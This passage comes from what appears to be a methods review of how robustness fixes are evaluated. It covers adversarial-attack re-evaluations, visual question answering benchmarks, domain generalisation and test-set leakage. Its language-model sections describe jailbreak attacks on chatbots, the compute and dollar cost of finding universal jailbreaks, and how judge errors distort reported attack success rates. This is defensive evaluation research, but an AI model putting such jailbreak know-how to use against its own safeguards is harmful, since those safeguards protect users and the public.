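They re-evaluated seven defences on 100 images each, fixing the problems in the attacks that the warnings pointed to. The original evaluations had reported robust accuracies between 32% and 95%, and the repaired attacks reduced all of them to 9% or less. As a control, they ran a 100-step attack on a standard adversarially trained model. The attack triggered no warnings, and the model's robust accuracy was 48%. One of the seven defences, an ensemble of several networks, had originally scored the same 48%, but against a 10-step attack. With 100 steps, it scored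 0%.

Pintor and colleagues also examined six more recent defences, most of them listed on a public benchmark, and all six set off the last warning. This made the published figures doubtful, but the researchers did not try to break the models. They caution that an attack that sets off no warnings may still be too weak, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

### Language models and the cost of an attack

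Attacks on text have no limit on pixel changes, so their strength depends largely on how many alternatives the attacker tries. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a retriever, a model that ranks documents by relevance to a query. Adversarial training seemed to reduce successful attacks much more when the attack's search was limited to 128 steps than when a wider search of up to 512 steps was allowed.

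Chatbot defences have had the same problem as image defences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 finding by Nasr and colleagues that attackers got past twelve published defences by adapting to each one. The defences' own evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks.

If a determined attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, the effort needed to succeed is more informative than the success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure that effort in computation. They tested the chatbot Qwen3-4B with and without extra safety training, using three kinds of jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules) and at most ten steps per request. The training lowered the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75% and of another from 86% to 83%, but raised that of the third, which uses gradients, from 36% to 67%.

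The compute figures also show that the training achieved little against an attacker who can choose among the three attacks. Before the training, the attack that needed the fewest arithmetic operations used 21.2 trillion per request, on average, to succeed on half the requests. After the training, the attack that needed the fewest used 24.5 trillion, about 16% more. Other attacks might need fewer, so these figures are also upper bounds on the compute an attacker needs.

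The number of attempts is a simpler measure of attacker effort. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes predicting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. The success rate on a single attempt isn't enough to predict this. Suppose 1% of first attempts succeed. If every request has an independent 1% chance on each attempt, 69 attempts per request will succeed on about half of them. But if 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, 69 attempts will still succeed on only 1%.

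*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. It describes a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI ran the toolkit on four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker using it would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost above $14,000. A developer could use the same method to compare one model before and after a fix. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI warns that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

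### When the judge is wrong

A program can score a reading-comprehension answer by comparing it with a reference. Jailbreak experiments produce thousands of long replies with no reference answers, so researchers usually have another model judge whether each attack succeeded. Any reply the judge mislabels is miscounted in the reported robustness.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, compared judges with human labels on 330 chatbot replies to jailbreaks. They had removed outright refusals, which are easy to judge. People counted a reply as a success only if it understood the harmful request and answered it completely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gives the number of successes in this dataset as 73, or 22%. From that number and the published error rates, we can work out the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

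| Judge | Real successes caught | "Success" verdicts that were right | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FSJ (a refusal-word filter and a safety classifier) | 0% | no such verdicts | 0% |
| StrongREJECT (a scoring rubric) | 26% | 69% | about 8% |
| HarmBench (prompted version) | 81% | 53% | 34% |
| JailbreakRadar (three yes-or-no criteria) | 99% | 24% | 92% |
| JailMeter (extracts the relevant parts first) | 95% | 93% | 22% |

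The same replies could thus be reported as a success rate of 0% or 92%. A judge's accuracy does not reveal this problem. The I-FSJ judge called every reply a failure and was still 78% accurate, because 78% of the replies were failures.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since JailbreakRadar is designed to count partial or indirect help as success. JailMeter also had an advantage because its designers built the dataset and chose the labelling rule.

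Mu, an independent researcher, compared six judges on this dataset and another one, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best on both. StrongREJECT came second, although it had done badly in Huang and colleagues' earlier comparison. Its F1, which combines the second and third columns of the table, was 85.0 in Mu's experiment and 37.5 in theirs, on the same dataset. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the underlying model, so a full description of a judge includes its model as well as its judging method.

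For a robustness fix, what matters is how these errors affect the difference between before and after. Let s be the true attack success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f its false-positive rate, here the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Then

reported success rate = r × s + f × (1 − s)

If the fix lowers s and does not change r or f, the reported drop is the true drop multiplied by (r − f). For JailbreakRadar in the table, r is 0.99 and f is about 0.91, so only about 8% of a true improvement would appear in the reported rate. A fix that cut successful attacks from 60% to 10% would appear to cut them by about 4 points. With the I-FSJ judge, the reported rate would show no improvement.

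Judge error can also create an apparent gain if the fix changes the replies that the judge misclassifies. Suppose that out of 100 attacked requests, a model answers 20 in full, refuses 20, and responds to the other 60 with willing but useless chatter. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success reports an attack success rate of 80%. If a fix teaches the model to refuse those 60 requests and the model still answers the same 20, the reported rate falls to 20% even though the fix has prevented no harmful answers. To rule this out, people need to label samples of replies from before and after the fix, because r and f may differ between them.

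Even a good judge can overstate the success rate when successes are rare. JADES had a false-positive rate of 3.9% on the 330 replies and detected about 92% of the successes. If a fix brought the true success rate down to 1%, the rate measured by a judge with those error rates would be nearly 5%, and most of the successes it counted would be false positives.

Strong attacks need more careful scoring than weak ones, partly because repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attack on a request ends as soon as the judge accepts a reply. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of failed attempts, independently each time, it would count about 40% of requests as broken after ten failed attempts on each. An adaptive attacker who uses the judge's verdicts as feedback may also do better at fooling the judge than at fooling the model.

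### Held-out attacks and adaptive attackers

Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Yet some of the most prominent public tests of 2026 use the same attacks on every model. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models with attacks from public competitions. For misuse involving chemical or biological weapons, it ranks 54 models by the chance that a single attempt breaks them.

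Fixed attacks make comparisons between fixes fair and repeatable, at least until developers start training on them, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. An adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill, time and budget, so if one team breaks fix A in a week and another fails to break fix B in a day, we learn little about which fix is better. Fixed attacks also represent many real attackers fairly well. FAR.AI found that some of the jailbreaks that worked used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

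But the evidence is strongly against substituting fixed attacks for adaptive ones. One defence that Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated compresses each image before classifying it. Two strong automatic attacks, prepared on the model without the compression, left it with 51% and 70% robust accuracy. An attack that took the compression into account left 1%. The automatic attacks had played no part in building the defence, so a developer could legitimately have presented them as held-out tests. Their results still overstated robust accuracy against an attacker who knew about the compression by at least 50 percentage points.

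An adaptive attack can't replace a held-out family either, because it estimates how badly the model can do when somebody targets the fix, while held-out attacks estimate how the model does on average against attacks that weren't aimed at the fix. If an adaptive attack succeeds, the fix is not secure, but it may still have removed many errors that would occur without any attacker. All seven defences that Pintor and colleagues tested did badly against the repaired attacks, but we can't tell from those scores which defence would cope best with an unfamiliar kind of noise.

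Which test matters more depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack the model. If it answers questions about a company's own manuals, misleading sentences will turn up by accident, and testing on held-out attack families is more informative. If it reads web pages whose owners profit from misleading it, those owners will adapt to the fix, so a developer who has tested the fix only on held-out attacks has no basis for calling it secure. A poor result on held-out attacks is useful in both cases, because a fix that fails against attacks not designed to defeat it is unlikely to withstand one that is.

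## 2020: choosing hyperparameters and features on the test distribution

A test set is no longer held out once a developer uses its scores to choose between versions of a fix. In 2020, researchers showed that this had badly distorted work on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. On one popular benchmark, random guessing beat the published methods on yes/no questions.

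### VQA-CP and the inverted answers

The benchmark is VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". Agrawal and colleagues built it in 2018 to penalise models that answer questions without using the image. For example, most questions that ask whether something is in the image have the answer yes, so a model can get most of them right by always answering yes. The team sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped the questions that shared a type and an answer, and randomly assigned each whole group to the training set or the test set. As a result, an answer that is common for one type of question in the training set is often rare for that type in the test set.

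In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Damien Teney and colleagues identified three faults in how researchers were using VQA-CP:

1. Most methods relied on knowing how the test set had been made. Some used the question types directly.
2. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost everyone chose hyperparameters and checkpoints on the test set, which is oracle selection.
3. Researchers checked ordinary accuracy on a different model. They retrained their method on VQA v2 and tested it there, where the answers are more evenly balanced.

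The regrouping left the test frequencies roughly the inverse of the training frequencies. To show how much a model could gain by exploiting this, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the photograph. It counts how often each answer goes with each type of question in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. Suppose 90% of the training answers for one type of question are yes and 10% are no. The program will answer no 90% of the time. If the test frequencies are exactly inverted, it will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of test questions. Guesses that followed the training frequencies would be right on only 18%.

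On the real test set, the inverted guesses scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on questions about numbers. The best published results in the comparison were 72.78% and 31.12%. The program scored almost zero on all other questions, because they have too many possible answers to guess.

A second baseline was a trained network blocked from giving its top-scoring answer. The block raised yes/no accuracy from 42.98% to 82.44% and overall test accuracy from 38.82% to 40.61%, but overall accuracy on items like the training data fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

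### What the random-image regulariser gained and lost

Nobody would deploy either of these programs. A third baseline looks more like a real fix, and it resembles several published methods. It uses a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that discourages some behaviour, in this case answering from the question alone. Teney and colleagues copied the training questions and paired each copy with a random other photograph, which gives the model no evidence for the correct answer. Training then minimises

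error on the real pairs + λ × probability of the correct answer on the random pairs

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

| Accuracy (%) | No regulariser | λ = 5 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP test, all questions | 38.82 | 51.15 | 55.37 |
| VQA-CP test, yes/no | 42.98 | 75.06 | 83.89 |
| VQA-CP test, number | 12.18 | 24.30 | 41.60 |
| VQA-CP test, other | 43.95 | 45.99 | 44.20 |
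| Held-out items from the training distribution | 64.73 | 59.28 | 54.24 |
| VQA v2, after retraining on VQA v2 | 59.93 | 59.22 | 57.24 |

A weight of 12 gave the highest overall test accuracy. It raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the test set and lowered it by 10.5 points on items from the training distribution. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on other questions rose by 0.25 points. On yes/no questions, the network's final accuracy was within a point of that of the inverted guesses, so it had probably learned to favour whichever answer was rare in training.

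The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have hidden most of the loss in ordinary accuracy, which seems to be only 2.7 points there. VQA v2 pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, so yes and no are about equally common. The regulariser works by reversing an imbalance in the training data, so it does little when the answers are already balanced.

Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same model, with the same training and hyperparameters, on both kinds of data. For VQA-CP, they suggest holding out 8,000 training items for the ordinary test. In the notation used for robustness fixes, C1 and A1 must come from the same model, and from the same checkpoint. If a developer reports the attacked score of one checkpoint and the clean score of another, the two scores don't describe any single model.

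With both scores from one model, we can work out when the regulariser pays. If a fraction p of questions come from a world with inverted answers, and the rest resemble the training data, the regulariser at λ = 12 raises overall accuracy only when

p × 16.55 > (1 − p) × 10.49

or when p is above about 39%. Nobody choosing λ on the VQA-CP test set would see this condition, because every item in that set comes from the inverted world.

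Choosing λ by overall accuracy also picks the wrong version of the method. Accuracy on the other questions was higher at λ = 5 than at λ = 12, and accuracy on ordinary items fell by about half as much. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on those other questions alone, a weight of 2 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.85% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 59.14% to 57.52%. They think a well-chosen weight does improve generalisation somewhat, but the improvement is about a ninth of the headline gain and only slightly larger than the loss in ordinary accuracy.

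Some published methods held up better. On the "other" questions alone, for example, gradient supervision raised test accuracy from 43.33% to 44.70% and ordinary accuracy from 54.74% to 56.10%. Researchers can therefore still use VQA-CP to detect real progress, but the gains are an order of magnitude smaller than the ones they had been competing over.

### Irrelevant image regions worked just as well

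A good score can also mislead people about why a method works. Two methods, HINT and SCR, use human attention maps or written explanations to identify which parts of a photograph matter for each question. HINT trains the model until ranking image regions by their influence on the answer gives the same order as the human ranking. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Each method raised VQA-CP accuracy by 8 to 10 points, apparently because the model had learned to rely on the right regions.

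Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so that the model learned to look at whatever people had considered irrelevant. In others they used random scores, either fixed at the start or redrawn on every pass through the data. The results are averages over five runs:

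| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

They then dropped the regions and added a term that pushes the model's score for every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training items was enough to reach 48.9%.

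Shrestha and colleagues' explanation is that all of these procedures make the model fit its training data less closely. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%. A model with a looser fit retains less of the training set's answer frequencies, which helps on a test set that inverts them. On VQA v2, where the frequencies don't change between training and test, every version scored below the original model.

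They add that a model that really used the photograph would not lose so much training accuracy. This argument is weaker than the control experiments, because answer frequencies help on the training data, so a model that stopped using them for good reasons would lose some accuracy there too. Training on relevant regions had some effect on which regions the models relied on, but no visible effect on accuracy. For HINT, about 30% of correct answers depended mainly on one of the three most relevant regions, a larger share than in the control versions.

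Developers can run the same kind of control on a robustness fix by keeping the whole procedure and replacing only the part that is supposed to improve robustness. For adversarial training on distracting sentences, the control might add the same number of harmless sentences in the same positions. If the attacked score rises just as much, the model has not learned to reject distractors, even if the gain is real and useful.

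### Luck and tuning to one shift

Choosing a setting on the test set makes its score look better than it should, partly through luck. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n items varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

√(a × (1 − a) / n)

With a = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this is 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points. Now suppose a developer compares 20 settings that are all equally good and whose errors are independent. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore look 1.58 × 1.87, or about 3 points, better than it is. The same calculation for other cases gives:

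| Test items | Best of 5 settings | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.7 points | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

These figures are close to the worst case. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so their scores rise and fall together. Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT trained on relevant regions and HINT trained on the wrong ones were both right or both wrong on about 90% of test items. If every pair among 20 settings agreed that often at 50% accuracy, their scores would have a correlation of 0.8. The gain from luck would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), falling from 3 points to about 1.3. It also shrinks when some settings are truly better than others, because more of the winner's lead comes from quality.

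Larger test sets reduce the role of luck, and scoring the winner once on fresh items removes it, but neither prevents tuning to one shift. The random-image regulariser gained 16.6 points at λ = 12, far more than luck could explain, and it would gain about as much on a million new questions with inverted answers. A larger test set would only make the developer more confident in λ = 12, which suits one difference between training and test data. The developer will find this out only by testing on data that differ from the training data in some other way.

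### Predictors chosen before the data are split

Developers also choose features, and chance can produce an excellent score even when the features are unrelated to the labels. A simulation in a standard statistics textbook shows this using cross-validation, a way of testing on scarce data. The analyst divides the samples into, say, five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set.

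The simulated data have 50 samples, half in each of two classes, and 5,000 numerical predictors for each sample. The predictors are random numbers with no connection to the classes, so no classifier can do better than 50% on new samples. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Find the 100 predictors that correlate best with the class labels across all 50 samples.
2. Build a classifier on those 100 predictors that gives each new sample the class of the most similar training sample.
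3. Estimate its error by cross-validation.

Over 50 repetitions, the average estimated error was 3%. The analyst would report 97% accuracy on pure noise.

The mistake is in the first step. With 50 samples, about 100 of 5,000 unrelated predictors will have a correlation of 0.29 or more with the labels by chance, and the analyst picked those. Because the analyst chose them using the labels of all 50 samples, the correlation is also present in the samples that cross-validation later sets aside. In a random group of ten samples, the chosen predictors had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels, when it should have been zero.

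The correct procedure repeats the choice for every group, using only the samples outside that group. The correlation in the left-out group then averages about zero. In a companion simulation with 20 samples and 500 random predictors, the whole procedure was rerun for each group. The estimated error averaged about 50%, as it should.

The same thing happens with real data. According to *10.4 Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a chapter section on choosing predictors, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined analyses with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation had estimated an error close to zero, but the error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples that were not used to choose the predictors. In one case, they could scramble the class labels and still get an estimated error of zero.

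*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this severe bias from a milder one, in which analysts search for candidate gene sets on the training data alone but then pick the set that scores best on the validation data and report that same score. The milder bias is the selection luck in the previous table. It is smaller because the analyst compares a limited number of finished classifiers, whereas in the severe version the test labels influence a choice among thousands of predictors.

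The textbook allows analysts to screen predictors before splitting the data if the screening doesn't use the labels, for instance by keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) challenges this exception. Screening within the training portion avoids the dispute and usually adds only some computing time.

### Choosing internal features or layers for a fix

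A fix that weakens or strengthens a model's internal features involves the same kind of search. Many researchers find candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) have 6,144 or 8,192 features each, which is more than the number of predictors in the textbook simulation.

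Suppose a developer has 25 attacked passages and 25 ordinary ones, and looks for features that are more active on the attacked ones. If 6,144 irrelevant features behaved like random predictors, about 120 of them would have a correlation of 0.29 or more with the attack label. A detector built on the best 100 could seem almost perfect in cross-validation yet be useless on new passages. The developer therefore has to choose the features again within each fold, or choose them once on passages that appear in no later test. All attacked versions of a passage should stay on the same side of the split, since they share most of their text.

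A developer may also try an edit at five strengths in each of 32 layers, which gives 160 candidates. If their scores were independent and near 50% on 250 passages, the best candidate would look about 8 percentage points better than it is. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could easily exceed the effect of the edit.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a useful precaution from the 2026 work on these features. It splits 1,200 text sequences three ways, with 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for scoring the features and 20% for testing interventions on them. The held-out text exposed a problem with ranking features by selectivity. Each of the twelve top features responded most to a token (a word or piece of a word) that occurred only 3 to 29 times in that text, too rarely for a meaningful intervention.

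*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features that respond to changes in the wording of a prompt and reports three checks on a chosen set of them. The first tests the set on fresh examples of the same changes. The second compares it with random sets of the same size from the same pool of candidates. The third leaves one type of change out of the selection and tests on that type alone. The random sets moved in the direction seen during selection about 76% of the time, so without that comparison, a similar figure for the chosen features would have looked like strong evidence.

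The rule for choosing features also matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared six rules by switching off the chosen features on held-out data. One rule, attribution, uses the training portion to estimate how much the output would change without a feature. In every setting tested, features chosen by attribution had larger held-out effects than those chosen by correlation. A feature can track an attack closely without influencing the model's answer, and weakening such a feature won't help.

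Side effects need their own held-out test. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) sets aside a pool of features and fresh text, then checks whether features predicted to have few side effects actually have few. The compared groups have similar predicted effects on the model, since otherwise a feature could look safe only because changing it does very little.

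None of these splits protects against a feature that tracks a quirk of the whole dataset, because the quirk is present in every part of it.

### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Holding out data is harder when the goal is to withstand a shift that nobody has seen yet. Researchers in a field called domain generalisation train a model on data from several sources, or domains, and test it on a new one. By 2020 they had proposed dozens of training methods, often without saying how they had chosen the hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They built a testbed, DomainBed, which compares nine training methods on seven image datasets under three rules:

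- Training-domain validation: set aside part of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model that does best on the pool. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out: for each setting, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and score each model on the domain it missed. Choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the test domain comes from the same population of domains as the others.
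- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection: choose the model that does best on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow 20 queries per method, one for each of 20 randomly drawn settings, and only at the end of training, so nobody can pick a lucky checkpoint.

They also repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, since a method may win only because its random search was lucky. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

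The rules' results differ most on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model sorts the digits into two classes. In two domains, the colour matches the class 90% and 80% of the time, and in the third it usually points to the wrong class. Shape gives the right class 75% of the time in every domain, because the designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A model trained on the first two domains will do better there by using colour than by using shape, but will then fail on the third. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method meant to avoid such shortcuts by learning features that support the same classifier in every training domain.

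| Selection rule | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | +2.1 |
| Oracle selection | 58.5 | 70.2 | +11.7 |

These figures are averages over the three possible test domains. IRM looks like a major advance under oracle selection but useless under training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on a fifth of the test domain and scored them on the other four fifths, so the 18.4 points that IRM gained from oracle selection come from tuning to the shift, not from luck.

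Across all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. This is partly because they gave ordinary training a large network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and a careful search for settings. Their ordinary training outscored the best published averages on four standard datasets. A developer who tunes a fix on 20 settings and compares it with an untuned original model risks crediting the fix with gains that came from tuning.

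### The case for limited oracle selection

The argument for using some test data is that validation on training domains can consistently choose the wrong model. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmarks for data that unfold over time, includes an artificial dataset that makes this easy to see. Each item is a signal with a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. The high-frequency part predicts the label 75% of the time in all domains. The low-frequency part predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

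| Model relies on | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 85% | 10% |
| High frequencies | 75% | 75% |

The low-frequency model will score about 10 points higher on any validation set from the training domains, and a larger set will show this gap more reliably. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tested nine training methods on three artificial datasets of this kind. When they selected on the training domains, all nine methods scored about 10%. With oracle selection, ordinary training scored 23.7%, IRM 54.1% and a related method called VREx 54.7%. It took oracle selection to see that IRM and VREx could partly avoid the shortcut.

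This is useful to someone developing training methods, but it didn't carry over to realistic data. On five real datasets, including brain recordings and sign-language videos, IRM and VREx averaged 63.2% and 60.6% with limited oracle selection, while ordinary training averaged 68.3%. Even the results on artificial data were only slightly better than guessing, which scores 50%.

The two sides concede a lot to each other. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues say that choosing a model on the test domain, known as oracle selection, is never valid in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject it for benchmarking but accept it for methods still in development, if researchers label the results as such and limit the queries. They also admit that validation on training domains may not be the right rule. Oracle selection raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%, so better models were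 available than those their preferred rule picked.

Limiting the queries does not stop every leak. A developer who already knows which settings work on the test set can restrict the search to values near them, then follow the official procedure exactly. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues warn about this, as do Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. A report on a fix should therefore give the range of settings searched and explain how it was chosen.

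Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several new domains at once, because one setting will rarely suit several different shifts. They measured leakage as the extra test accuracy that oracle selection gives over validation on training domains. On two image datasets whose domains differ in style or background, they got the following results:

| Test domains | Leakage, one at a time | Two at a time | Three at a time |
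|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 points | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 points | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 points | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With three test domains, leakage fell by between 35% and 79%. How much this helps depends on how different the domains are. A setting tuned to distracting sentences could suit both AddSent and its variants with the distractor in another position, even though they would count as several test sets. Yu and colleagues validate on training domains to keep comparisons fair, but doubt that this is the best guide to performance under a shift.

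They also point out that pretraining can introduce information about the test domain before anyone chooses a setting. They took a network pretrained on labelled photographs and tested it on a dataset of household and office objects. Retraining only its last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on new domains, compared with 65.5% for retraining the whole network, so most of the performance came from the pretraining. Comparing the same model before and after a robustness fix removes part of this problem, since both versions had the same pretraining, but it does not help if the original model had already seen the attacked test items.

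### Validation data that weaken the shortcut

Developers can avoid some of this dispute by choosing models on validation data that differ from the training data but don't come from the final test. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, reserved a separate environment for this purpose. In one experiment on hospital data, they added an artificial feature made by copying the correct label and flipping it with a certain probability. In the hardest case, this probability averaged 10% across the training environments, so the feature was a strong shortcut there. It was 50% in the validation environment and 90% in the test environment. At 50%, the feature carries no information about the label, so the best model in the validation environment is one that ignores it. A developer can choose that model without knowing that the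 feature will be misleading in the test.

Better selection doesn't guarantee better training methods. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the hospital records, training methods designed for new domains beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was strong, and then only slightly.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, build their validation set from the training domains alone. They first train a network to extract the features that distinguish those domains once the label is known, which tend to be the shortcut. For each validation item, they then find another with nearly the same extracted features but a different label. This method might match a photograph of a cow on grass with one of a camel on grass, so that the background no longer helps predict the label. They balance the training data in the same way.

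On Colored MNIST, their method averaged 71.2% without using the test domain, slightly more than IRM achieved with oracle selection in DomainBed. On the domain with reversed colours, it scored 69.7%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. An important limit is that the network can extract a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength differs between training domains, so neither the balancing nor the selection will remove one that is equally strong in all of them.

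A separate attack family is the equivalent, for a robustness fix, of a separate validation environment. A developer with three families could train on one, choose settings on another and keep the last for the final score. This leaves less variety for training, which may weaken the fix. A developer who needs all three for training and selection can still publish the scores, but should label them as oracle results and state how many versions they compared.

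## 2020 to 2026: whether gains carry over to natural questions

A model that withstands unfamiliar attacks does not necessarily give better answers to the questions people ordinarily ask. Many developers have hoped that it would, because hard training examples might force a model to read more carefully in general. In a randomised experiment in 2021, however, training on hard examples gave worse results on most datasets than training on the same number of ordinary ones.

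### Writing questions to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write questions while a model answers them live, and they try to make it fail. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, compared this with ordinary question writing:

1. They took 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, from a version of Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google.
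2. They trained two pretrained language models, BERT and ELECTRA, on 23,100 questions from the same source.
3. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model present. Workers in every group saw the same pool of passages and wrote five questions for each passage they were given.
4. They paid everyone 75 cents per passage. Workers in the two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay.
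5. They had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, and threw out everything by any writer whose questions failed this check too often.

In total, 984 people took part, 741 of them as question writers. They produced over 150,000 questions in seven months, at a cost of about $50,000.

The team then built training sets of equal size. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second had the same number of questions per passage, drawn at random from all the questions the BERT group had written, including those that had not fooled the model. The third had the same number per passage, drawn from the ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 training questions, and the corresponding sets for ELECTRA had about 14,600. The team trained each model ten times on each set and averaged the scores.

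Random assignment matters because an adversarial dataset usually differs from an existing ordinary one in its passages, size and writers. People who choose a harder task with a bonus may also be more skilled or careful. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a consistent difference between their questions must come from the task of trying to fool a model, including the bonus for succeeding.

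### Better on adversarial sets, worse on most others

Kaushik and colleagues tested the trained models on three earlier adversarial datasets, whose writers had tried to fool RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF. They also used the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 competition on reading comprehension. One of the twelve, DROP, is itself adversarial, because its creators accepted only questions that existing models got wrong. The other eleven fit the looser definition of natural questions. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, averaged within each group of datasets:

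| Training questions | Three adversarial sets | DROP | Other eleven MRQA sets | Original validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 26.7 | 37.2 | 47.4 | 73.5 |
| BERT-fooling only | 32.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 | 41.4 |
| Random draw from the BERT group only | 33.5 | 38.1 | 43.0 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary only | 24.3 | 24.4 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Original + BERT-fooling | 36.9 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 72.6 |
| Original + random draw | 37.0 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 72.8 |
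| Original + ordinary | 28.7 | 40.2 | 48.4 | 73.0 |

When the new questions replaced the original data, the BERT-fooling set beat the ordinary set by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points on the three adversarial datasets. Among the MRQA datasets, it did better only on DROP, by 9.7 points. It did worse on the other eleven, by between 1.3 points on RACE (school exam questions) and 10.2 points on NewsQA and TextbookQA.

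Adding the new questions to the original data is closer to what a developer would do. With this approach, the gains over ordinary questions on the three adversarial datasets were 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points, but RoBERTa still did worse on all eleven other datasets. Adding the BERT-fooling questions lowered the score on the original validation set by only 0.9 points, from 73.5 to 72.6, while the average on the eleven other datasets fell by 5.3. An in-domain regression check would therefore have missed most of the damage, even though the in-domain questions came from real searches.

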